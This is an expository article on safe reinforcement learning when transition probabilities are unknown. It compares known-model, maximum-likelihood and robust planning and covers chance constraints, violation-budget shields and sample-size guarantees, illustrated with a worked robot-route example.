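# Safety constraints under unknown transition probabilities: maximum-likelihood, known-model and robust planning, and how many samples each needs

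## What does it mean to be safe when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Safe planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing actions with random effects so that a harmful outcome stays rare. It arises in robot navigation around obstacles, self-driving cars, chemical plants and medical treatment. In most of these settings, nobody knows exactly how likely each outcome is, so the planner has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of samples, taken from a simulator or a record of past outcomes. Much of the work on this problem belongs to safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to maximize reward while staying within a safety limit.

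### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The transition probability P(s, a, s') is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. It depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The support of an action in a given state is the set of next states with non-zero probability. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total.

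A robot has to make a trip and can take either of two routes. The fast route has a higher reward but ends in a crash with probability 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the slow route. The safety constraint allows crashes in at most 5% of trips. As an MDP, the example has a start state and two final states, "arrived" and "crashed". Its four transition probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06 for the fast route and 0.99 and 0.01 for the slow one. Both routes have the same support, since each can end in either final state. The robot does not know these four probabilities and can only estimate them.

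A policy is a rule for picking the next action based on what has happened so far. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map from every finite history of states and actions to a probability distribution over actions. A policy may therefore use the past and choose actions at random. Neither is necessary to maximise reward without constraints in a finite MDP, because some policy that always picks the same action in a given state does as well as any other.

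*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), deals with the common case in which later rewards count for less but a crash counts in full whenever it happens. In that case, an optimal policy without memory is not guaranteed to exist under a safety limit.

Once the policy is fixed, every event has a definite probability, including the event that the robot ever crashes. That probability depends on P, so an agent that does not know P cannot simply compute whether its policy is safe.

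### Two forms of constraint

A safety specification can mark some states as bad and require that the probability of ever reaching one of them, with no time limit, is at most p, the violation limit. In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues posed the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward among all those that meet this limit. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix a final time step T and require that, with a prescribed probability, the agent stays in a safe set at every step up to T.

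Besides collisions, the form covers rules about the order of events, such as "never enter the loading bay before the light has turned green", where no single location is bad in itself. The 2026 robust-shielding paper handles these rules, provided that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Its construction adds a small automaton to the state to track how far the history has gone towards breaking the rule. Breaking the rule then means reaching a bad state of the enlarged MDP.

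The other common form is the constrained MDP (CMDP). Each step brings a reward and also a cost, and the limit applies to the expected total cost. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use trips of H steps, with rewards r and costs c between 0 and 1, and write the problem as:

maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ b

The cost can stand for fuel, wear or minutes above a speed limit. Because the constraint applies to an average, it does not distinguish a small harm on every trip from a large harm on a few. For example, a cost of 0.04 on every trip and a cost of 1 on 4% of trips both average 0.04. Chen and colleagues object to cost constraints in safety-critical work because a policy can violate safety on every trajectory and still comply, as long as the total cost stays small.

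Liu and colleagues also distinguish two standards of success. Strict feasibility requires the returned policy to have an expected cost of at most b, while relaxed feasibility allows up to b + ε, for some small tolerance ε. The difference matters when b is small. With a crash limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, the relaxed standard would let the robot take the fast route on every trip.

### A crash limit as a cost limit

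The limit on the probability of a bad state is a special case of the limit on expected cost. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave a short proof. In their model a bad state ends the trip. They charge a cost of 1 once, as the process leaves the bad state for an added resting state, and 0 for everything else. The total cost C of a trip is then 1 if the trip contains a bad state and 0 if it does not. The expectation of such a variable equals the probability that it is 1:

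E[C] = 1 · Pr(C = 1) + 0 · Pr(C = 0) = Pr(the trip reaches a bad state)

So "probability at most p" is a cost constraint with b = p. The drone-routing paper *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) assigns the cost to the step into the failure state, which gives the same total for any trip that starts outside that state. In the two-route example, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for entering "crashed", and its expected cost must not exceed 0.05.

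The equality holds only if the cost is incurred at most once per trip. Many algorithms add a cost of 1 for every step spent in a bad state, so the expected cost is the expected number of bad steps. Suppose a policy enters a forbidden area on 4% of trips and stays there for ten steps each time. The probability of a violation is 0.04, but the expected cost is 0.4. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the general relation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of at least one bad step is at most the sum of each step's probability of being bad, which equals the expected number of bad steps. A policy that keeps this expected number below p is therefore safe in the probability sense, but many policies that are safe in that sense do not keep it below p.

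The stricter test can reduce reward. Chen and colleagues showed that the loss is at most λpT/(T + 1) if the agent can choose from all possible randomised rules. λ is a Lagrange multiplier that measures how much reward the agent would gain if the per-step constraint were loosened slightly. The loss is small where safety is easy to achieve but can be large where it is hard.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes the probability form and the cumulative-cost form as not equivalent. This does not contradict Geibel and Wysotzki. If a robot can leave the bad area and enter it again, a cost that depends only on the present step is the same for a first violation as for a fifth. The two forms become equal again if the state includes a flag that flips at the first violation and the cost applies only when it flips.

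The proof also requires an undiscounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total. A policy that crashes at that step on 10% of trips would have a discounted cost of 0.037 and would meet a limit of 0.05.

### Chance in the world and ignorance of the odds

This problem involves both aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about the process. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the two with a choice among biased coins. A player who wants heads and knows every bias picks the best coin and may still lose, while a player who does not know the biases cannot be sure which coin is best or how good the best one is.

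More data reduces ignorance about a system but not its randomness. In an example from Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), *Decision-making under uncertainty*, a car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. A better scale would narrow that range, but the car's speed would still vary slightly each time it accelerated with the same force. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), the distinction matters in practice because ignorance can be a reason to gather information or restrict operation, whereas randomness may call for robust control even after further data. An MDP with unknown transition probabilities involves both, since its transitions are random and the agent doesn't know their probabilities.

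A safety guarantee therefore needs two separate numbers. The violation limit p says how often the agent may fail. The error probability δ says how often the certificate itself may be wrong because the samples were misleading. Together they give a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct":

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, the policy reaches a bad state with probability at most p.

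For the robot, p = 0.05 limits the proportion of trips that end in a crash, while δ = 0.01 limits the proportion of data sets that lead to a false safety certificate. If a hundred engineers each collected their own samples and followed the same valid procedure, on average at most one would get a false certificate. That engineer's robot would have a crash probability above 5% on every trip, and δ does not limit how far above. Counting both risks, the chance of a crash on a given trip can be as high as (1 − δ)p + δ, or 5.95% here. An engineer who wants this overall chance below 5% has to set p somewhat lower.

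The meaning of δ varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use it for the violation limit. Mestres and colleagues do the same, and write δ̄ for the statistical error. In the robust-shielding paper, δ is the confidence, so a good value is 0.95 rather than 0.05.

### Three ways to plan

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared three approaches in their 2026 experiments. Known-model planning uses the true transition probabilities. Maximum-likelihood planning estimates each transition's probability by its observed frequency and treats the estimate as exact. Robust planning considers every transition distribution consistent with the data at confidence 1 − δ, and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety limit under all of them.

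The plausible distributions form an uncertainty set. A robust MDP is an MDP with such sets in place of exact probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys these models. When a lower and an upper bound on each probability define the set, the model is an interval MDP. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that shows 400 heads in 1,000 tosses. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 0.4, while an uncertainty set might run from 0.3 to 0.5.

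### What the learner knows in advance

The possible guarantees depend on what the learner knows before it sees any data. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three cases. In a white-box problem, the learner knows all transition probabilities. In a grey-box problem, it knows the support of every action but not the probabilities. For example, the robot knows that each route can end in arrival or in a crash, but not how often each happens. In a black-box problem, the learner does not know the support either, so the robot does not know at the outset whether the slow route can end in a crash.

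When the support is unknown, black-box guarantees usually assume a known lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. The learner can then infer the support from data, using some of its allowed error probability and additional samples. If it knows neither the support nor p_min, a guarantee about what will ever happen is impossible in general. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a repeatedly tossed coin. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. The problem is milder over a fixed number of steps, because a transition too rare to appear in a large sample is also unlikely to cause harm in a short run.

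Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Chemists typically have bounds on reaction rates, which makes p_min available. An engineer may know that a component can fail but have no lower bound on its error rate, and the grey-box assumption fits that case better. As Kueffner and colleagues set them up, both kinds of problem also require that the learner can see which state it is in and which actions are available there, since overlooking one action can change the answer completely.

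### How the learner samples

The most convenient source of samples is a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) notes that this removes the need for exploration. Theorists therefore use generative models to study how much data a problem needs, apart from the difficulty of exploring.

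In the online setting, the learner can only start from the initial state, choose actions and observe where they lead. As *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out, it gains information only about the state it currently occupies. A state that the process reaches once in a thousand runs therefore takes about a thousand runs to sample once, however important it is for safety. The two-route example does not show this difficulty, because its only decision comes at the start and the learner can sample either route on every run. If the runs take place in the real world, collecting data also causes actual crashes.

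In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed data set. Wachi and colleagues count this as an advantage for safety, because the learner takes no risks in the environment during training. The drawback is that the learner cannot choose what data to collect. Kueffner and colleagues observe that bounds from such data can still be correct with the stated confidence, but may be too wide to be useful. For example, a log of 5,000 trips on a fast route and 40 on a slow one would give a precise estimate of the fast route's crash rate, but a very uncertain estimate for the slow route, which is the safer of the two.

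## What can be guaranteed when the transition probabilities are known?

When every transition probability is known, a planner can calculate the crash probability of any policy before using it. The guarantee that a policy stays within the crash limit has no error probability δ, because it doesn't depend on samples that could be misleading. Known-model planning is the benchmark for the other two approaches, because a policy built from estimates can get more reward than the known-model optimum only by breaking the limit.

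### The smallest possible risk

Before looking for reward, the planner has to check whether any policy can meet the limit. Let β*(s) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

β*(s) = 1 if s is bad

β*(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s') β*(s') otherwise, with the sum over next states s'

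The equation can have several solutions. For example, a value of 1 in every state always solves it, even if some policy is perfectly safe. The correct solution is the smallest one, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on probabilistic shielding.

Value iteration is the usual way to approximate it. The planner starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose a robot stands on an icy ramp. If it drives on, it crashes with probability 0.02, arrives with probability 0.48 and otherwise slides back to its starting point. It can also reverse into a yard, where the only way out ends in a crash with probability 0.1 and in arrival otherwise. The four states are "ramp", "yard", "arrived" and "crashed".

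After one round, the yard has its correct value of 0.1. The ramp's value is still 0 because the calculation for reversing used the yard's old value of 0. From the second round onward, driving on is the better action, and each round computes the ramp's new value as 0.02 + 0.5 × its previous value. These values approach 0.04, the solution of β = 0.02 + 0.5β.

| Round | Ramp, iterating from below | Ramp, iterating from above |
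|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.0375 | 0.0475 |

Ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound, so stopping it early is dangerous. A planner that stopped after round 4 would report that a limit of 0.036 is achievable, although no policy gets below 0.04. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes a sequence of upper bounds. In the example, that sequence starts at 1 for the ramp and the yard and at 0 for "arrived".

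The upper bound β must also be inductive, meaning that applying the right-hand side once more does not raise it in any state. For the ramp, a value of 0.05 meets this condition because 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.045, but 0.03 does not because it would rise to 0.035. If β is inductive, every state has at least one action for which the expected value of β at the next state is no higher than its current value.

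In the two-route example, β* at the start is 0.01, the crash probability of the slow route. The limit is 0.05, so the safest policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, or slack, of 0.04.

### The linear program for a constrained MDP

The function β* takes no account of reward. To find the best policy under a cost limit, planners usually solve a linear program whose variables are visit frequencies, also called occupancy measures. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define q_h(s, a) as the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. For trips of H steps with reward r, cost c and limit b, the program is:

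maximise Σ q_h(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions, subject to

- Σ q_h(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b, with the same sum;
- Σ_a q_1(s, a) = 1 for the initial state and 0 for every other state;
- Σ_a q_{h+1}(s', a) = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) P(s, a, s') for every state s' and every step h before the last;
- q_h(s, a) ≥ 0.

The third condition makes the probability of being in s' equal to the total probability flowing into it, and is the only place the transition probabilities appear. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of the frequencies, which makes the problem linear. The program has one variable for each combination of step, state and action, so trips of 100 steps through 1,000 states with four actions give 400,000 variables.

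A solution translates directly into a policy. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s at step h as q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b. For example, if the agent has probability 0.3 of being in a state at some step and probability 0.24 of being there and taking a particular action, the policy picks that action in that state 80% of the time. For crash limits without a time horizon, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state.

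In an unconstrained MDP, a planner can work backwards and pick the best action in each state separately, so it does not need the linear program. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, point out that the Bellman operator cannot characterise the best policy once there are constraints. Whether a risky action is acceptable in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes in all the others, and the linear program optimises over all the states together.

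### Why the best policy may randomise

Suppose the fast route is worth a reward of 10 and the slow route 6, whether or not the robot crashes. If the robot takes the fast route with probability x, its crash probability is

0.06x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.05x

The crash probability is at most 0.05 when x, the probability of taking the fast route, is at most 0.8. Reward rises with x, so the best policy takes the fast route 80% of the time and has a crash probability of exactly 0.05. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. A robot that never randomises has to take the slow route every time and earns 6. Raising the crash limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would let x rise to 1 and add 0.8 to the expected reward.

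The 5% is the crash probability before the robot randomly chooses a route. Once it has chosen the fast route, the probability for that trip is 6%. Keeping the risk at the start of every trip to at most 5% requires applying the limit to each route separately, which leaves only the slow route.

Optimal policies generally need little randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints on discounted totals, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one constraint, this policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. The linear program for finite models shows why. Each additional constraint allows one more non-zero frequency at a corner of the feasible region, and a linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner.

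The simple form of the program requires reward and cost to have the same horizon or the same discount factor. This excludes the problem that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues study, which combines discounted rewards with an undiscounted crash limit. They also want the agent to stay safe while it learns the rewards, and they consider linear programming too slow for large models. They instead use a shield, which restricts the agent to choices that keep the safety specification satisfied.

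### Shields that block single actions

The original shields excluded bad states altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield in advance by solving a game in which the environment may respond to each action in any way that a coarse model permits. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent picks it. It has to look ahead because a car heading for a cliff, for example, must slow down long before the edge. In the two-route example no such shield exists, because either route can end in a crash.

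Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow some risk. For each action, they calculate the smallest violation probability that is still achievable after taking it. The shield permits action a if

k × (smallest risk after a) ≤ (smallest risk after the safest action)

The factor k lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is stricter. Jansen and colleagues write it as δ, which is unrelated to the error probability. In the two-route example, the risk is 0.06 on the fast route and 0.01 on the other. If k is above 1/6, the shield blocks the fast route and the robot earns 6. Otherwise, the shield permits the fast route on every trip, with a crash probability of 0.06, so no value of k produces the 80% mixture.

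Over a longer trip, risks that are acceptable individually can add up to an unacceptable total. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with three states in a row. The last state carries an unavoidable 10% risk. In each of the first two, the agent can either move on safely or take an action with a 10% risk. Taking one risky action brings the total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and taking both brings it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With a limit of 0.2, the second risky action is therefore acceptable only if the agent did not take the first. A shield based only on the current state cannot make this distinction.

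Heck and colleagues also observed this failure in experiments with a variant of the shield that compares differences in risk instead of ratios. In a power-management task with a reward-seeking agent, the violation probability was 0.479 despite a limit of 0.01, the same as with no shield. The ratio version was too strict. Every task had a policy with no risk, so the right-hand side of the rule was zero and the shield blocked every risky choice.

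### A shield with a violation budget

The 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall adds a number y to the state. In their later work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it the violation budget: the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from this point on. It starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action and also a budget v(s') for each state that may come next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

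- v(s') ≥ β(s') for every next state s';
- Σ_a x(a) Σ_s' P(s, a, s') v(s') ≤ y.

The first condition ensures that at least the safest policy can meet each state's budget. A bad state has β = 1, so its budget is always 1. The second condition keeps the expected next budget from exceeding the current one. Because β is inductive, the agent always has at least one acceptable choice.

The proof of safety is by induction on the number of steps. In any state that is not bad, the probability of a violation within zero steps is 0, which is within the budget. Suppose the probability of a violation within n steps never exceeds the budget. The probability within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities over the next states. This is at most the average next budget, which the second condition keeps at or below y. The bound therefore holds for every n, and also for the probability of a violation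 at any time. Since the budget starts at p, the policy meets the limit.

In the two-route example, "crashed" needs a budget of 1 and "arrived" needs 0. The expected next budget is therefore the crash probability, 0.01 + 0.05x, and the condition gives x ≤ 0.8 as before. The learning agent can choose the slow route for certain, the 80:20 mixture, or any mixture of these two options.

In the three-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2, which can change during the trip. If it moves on safely, it can keep the full 0.2, which covers the 0.19 for a risky action in the second state. If it takes the risky action at once, its budget in the second state can be at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111. That is too little to take another risky action with certainty, but enough to take one with a probability of about 12%.

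### Sound and least restrictive

A shield is sound if every policy that obeys it meets the safety specification. It is least restrictive if it rules out no safe policy, so the agent can still earn the highest reward that any safe policy achieves. A shield that always enforces the safest action is sound, but in the two-route example it reduces the reward from 9.2 to 6.

Heck and colleagues proved that, when the limit on the probability of failure is strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no shield that guarantees safety without interfering with safe policies, if the shield's decisions depend only on the history and the agent's proposed action. In their example, the process moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and an action that leads to certain failure. With a limit of 0.5, the agent may take the fatal action in one of the states but not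 in both. When the agent proposes it in one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it may let an unsafe policy through.

The budget shield avoids this result because it receives more information. The agent has to divide its budget before it knows which state comes next. It can assign 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

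Hamel-De le Court and colleagues showed that with the exact β*, the best policy under the shield is the best of all safe policies. With an approximate β, the reward approaches that of the best safe policy as β becomes more accurate, provided the problem has some slack. Without slack, even a tiny overestimate at the start would exceed p, and the planner could not build the shield.

Their 2026 paper on robust shielding bounds the loss, and its result includes a known model as a special case. If total reward never exceeds B in absolute value and β is too high by at most e, the loss is at most 2B · e / (e + p − β(start)). For the two routes, suppose B = 10 and β is 0.001 too high at the start and at most 0.001 too high elsewhere. The loss is then at most 20 × 0.001/0.04 = 0.5.

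In tests with known safety dynamics, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined the shield with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The shielded agent met violation limits ranging from 0.001 to 0.05 throughout training in every environment. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established methods without a shield, seemed to learn the constraint but failed to optimise reward. The shield slowed learning most in a bridge-crossing task, where the shortest path was too risky and the agent had to find a detour.

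### What the approach assumes

All of these guarantees require correct probabilities for every transition that affects safety, but the rest of the model can remain unknown. In a version of Pac-Man, for example, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left the coins out of the safety calculation because coins affect only the score. The calculation still had more than 100,000 states. They describe the assumption of known safety dynamics as strong, though most work on shielding makes it.

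The older shields of Alshiekh and colleagues need less information, because their model only has to include everything that could happen, not how likely it is. Enforcing a limit such as 5% requires the probabilities themselves, which in practice often come from data. Jansen and colleagues, for instance, observed how other agents moved in small test arenas and used the frequency of each move as its probability. Errors in these estimates matter because the 80:20 mixture exactly meets the 5% limit. If the fast route's true crash probability were 0.07 instead of 0.06, the robot would crash on 5.8% of trips.

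## Why can a plan built on maximum-likelihood estimates be unsafe?

The simplest way to plan without the true transition probabilities is to count. If a planner samples action a in state s a total of N(s, a) times, and N(s, a, s') of those samples lead to s', the estimate is

P̂(s, a, s') = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a)

Statisticians call this observed frequency the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) because no other value makes the data more probable. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, call maximum-likelihood planning the "plug-in" approach. When there is a safety limit, the planner solves the same constrained problem as before but uses P̂ in place of P.

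The estimate is unbiased, so its average over all possible data sets equals the true probability. But the estimate from a single data set can be too high or too low, and the plug-in method does not account for this error.

### Estimates on the wrong side of the limit

In the two-route example, the fast route has a true crash probability of 0.06, just above the limit of 0.05. If an engineer samples each route 100 times, the fast route has 5 or fewer crashes with probability 0.44. Its estimated crash probability is then within the limit, so the plug-in plan takes it on every trip, even though the true risk exceeds the limit.

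If the fast route shows at least 6 crashes, the plan usually chooses between the two routes at random. It takes the fast route with probability (0.05 − ŝ)/(f̂ − ŝ), where f̂ and ŝ are the estimated crash probabilities for the fast and slow routes.

| Crashes in 100 fast trips | Crashes in 100 slow trips | Share of fast trips in the plan | True crash probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
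| 5 or fewer | any number | 100% | 0.060 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 83% | 0.052 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 80% | 0.050 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 57% | 0.039 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 44% | 0.032 | 7.8 |

The plan also breaks the limit in the second row, where the data happen to include no crashes on the slow route. Counting this case, about half of all data sets lead to an unsafe policy. Most of the other half lead to a safe policy that earns less than the known-model optimum of 9.2.

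A single crash in the data can change the plan considerably. If the data contain one crash on the slow route, going from five to six crashes on the fast route reduces the share of fast trips from 100% to 80%. Badings and colleagues write that optimal policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that errors in these probabilities undermine a shield's guarantee, and they observed violations in experiments with shields built on point estimates.

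### Optimisation favours lucky errors

The problem gets worse when the planner has many actions to choose from. Suppose the limit is 2% and each of 20 actions has a true crash rate of 5%, so none is safe. The engineer samples each action 50 times. An action appears safe if it crashes at most once, which happens with probability 0.28. The probability that all 20 actions crash at least twice is about 0.72²⁰, or 0.0014, so at least one unsafe action appears safe in more than 99% of data sets. At least one action shows no crashes at all in about 80% of data sets.

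Although each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, the lowest one is biased downward. Actions that look more dangerous than they are don't offset this, because the planner avoids them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed by the result. In the paper's example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so that is the expected disappointment.

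In an MDP, the chosen policy depends on the random errors in the data. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the estimated model therefore does not give an unbiased estimate of that policy's value. The same applies to the policy's crash probability.

### How large the errors can be

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, studied how errors in an estimated model affect the value of a policy. For a fixed policy with discounted rewards, the value is

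V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = (I − γP)⁻¹R

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, R is the vector of expected rewards in each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The plug-in method replaces P and R with their estimates. Unbiased estimates of the transition probabilities can still give a biased estimate of the value, because the formula is not linear in P.

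For example, the robot on the icy ramp from the previous section slides back with probability 0.5, so it needs 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 attempts on average to leave the ramp by driving on. Suppose half of all data sets gave an estimate of 0.4 for sliding back and the other half gave 0.6. The estimates would be correct on average, but they would imply 1.67 and 2.5 attempts, which average 2.08 rather than 2.

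For a fixed policy, this bias is usually much smaller than the random error. Mannor and colleagues showed that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples for the least-sampled action that the policy uses.

Mannor and colleagues tested their results on data from a mail-order company that had to decide which customers should receive a catalog. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. The model had 64 states, based on how recently customers had bought something, how many items they had bought and the average price. They split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations and built a separate model from each part.

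The company's existing policy had an average value of $28.54 in the full data. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, so the bias was negligible, but their standard deviation was $0.97, and about 95% of them lay between $26.59 and $30.49. Errors of several percent were common even with hundreds of thousands of observations.

The bias was much larger for policies that Mannor and colleagues optimised on the same data. They chose the policy that looked best on 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and then evaluated it on the remaining 99%. On average, the estimate from the 1% sample was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59. With 20% of the data, the bias was still 1.6%. These figures are for reward, but with a crash limit, lucky estimation errors make a policy look safer rather than more profitable.

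Mannor and colleagues propose evaluating the chosen policy on a separate validation sample. This removes the selection bias, but the new estimate still has random error. In the example with 20 actions, if the engineer took 50 fresh samples of the chosen action, they would contain at most one crash with probability 0.28, so the check would approve an unsafe action more than a quarter of the time. Splitting the data also leaves less of it for finding a good policy.

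### Outcomes that never appear in the data

If an outcome does not occur in the sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is zero. The slow route has a 1% crash probability, so 100 independent samples of it contain no crashes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In those cases, the route appears completely safe.

The error is more serious when the policy repeats the action many times. Suppose a warehouse robot makes the same turn 100 times per shift, with a 1% chance of hitting a shelf each time. The probability of at least one collision per shift is about 63%. If the sample of 100 turns contains no collision, this probability is zero under the plug-in model. Planning further ahead does not correct the error, because the model contains no path to a collision.

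Many of the zero probabilities in an estimated model are correct. In the catalog data, fewer than 10% of the transitions between states could occur. For example, a customer with three past purchases cannot go back to having two. But the counts alone are not enough to tell an impossible transition from a rare one. Mannor and colleagues treat every transition that does not appear in the data as impossible, and acknowledge that this adds a bias their formulas leave out.

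### A solvable problem can appear to have no solution

Errors in the other direction can make every policy look unsafe. An MDP without constraints has an optimal policy under any estimated model, but HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out that a constrained MDP may have no solution under the estimated probabilities even though it has one under the true probabilities.

How often this happens depends on the safest policy's slack. In the two-route example, if the limit were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the slow route would meet it with no slack. With 100 samples per route, 26% of data sets would have at least two crashes on each route, so the planner would find no acceptable policy. With a limit of 0.02, this would happen in about 7% of data sets, and with the original limit of 0.05, in only about 3 in 10,000.

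HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues solve this problem by letting the planner choose a policy together with transition probabilities from a region around the estimates. The region contains the true model with high probability, so a solution exists with at least that probability. However, the planner can pick the model in which the constraint is easiest to meet, so the guarantee allows the true cost to exceed the limit by a tolerance ε, which is not enough if the limit is strict.

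### Smoothing and prior means

Laplace smoothing is a common way to avoid zero estimates. It adds one imaginary observation of every possible outcome. If each trip either ends in a crash or doesn't, the estimated crash probability after k crashes in n trips becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 trips without a crash, the estimate is 1/102, or about 0.01, instead of zero. The same formula gives the Bayesian posterior mean of the crash probability when all values between 0 and 1 are considered equally likely beforehand.

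In the two-route example, smoothing raises both estimates, which makes the plan more cautious and reduces the share of data sets that lead to an unsafe policy from about 50% to 34%. This improvement is specific to the example, because smoothing can also lower an estimate. Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 next states, one of which is a crash, and 6 of 100 samples are crashes. Adding one imaginary observation for each state lowers the estimated crash probability from 0.06 to 7/1,100, or about 0.006, which makes the action look almost ten times safer.

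A guarantee requires a bound on how far the true probability may be from the estimate, and smoothing does not provide one. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses Laplace smoothing to make every estimated transition probability positive, but gets its error bounds from a separate inequality. Smoothing can also make the analysis harder. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) adapts an earlier proof that needed extra terms for the smoothing error. The adapted proof uses unsmoothed estimates and drops those terms. Its PAC guarantee comes from a condition on the number of samples.

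Bayesian averages have a further limitation. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a Bayesian version of Mannor and colleagues' result, in which a policy's average value over all plausible models differs from its value in the estimated model. For example, suppose a crash happens only if the same fault occurs twice in a row, and 100 samples contained no faults. A model with a fault probability of 1/102 gives a crash probability of about 0.0096%. Averaging the crash probability over all plausible fault probabilities gives 0.019%, about twice as much.

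A Bayesian method can keep the range of plausible values for each transition probability instead of only the average. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) learns an interval for each probability and plans against these intervals. The resulting policies were conservative, and their predicted performance was reliable.

### Why estimates work for reward but not for a strict limit

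The plug-in method becomes more reliable with more data because its estimates converge to the true probabilities. The chance that the fast route appears to meet the limit is 44% with 100 samples, about 10% with 1,000, and around 1 in 100,000 with 10,000.

For reward without constraints, the method is also about as efficient as any method can be. Agarwal and colleagues assume a generative model, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plug-in policy is within ε of the best possible value if the number of samples for each state and action is of the order of

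log(|S||A| / ((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

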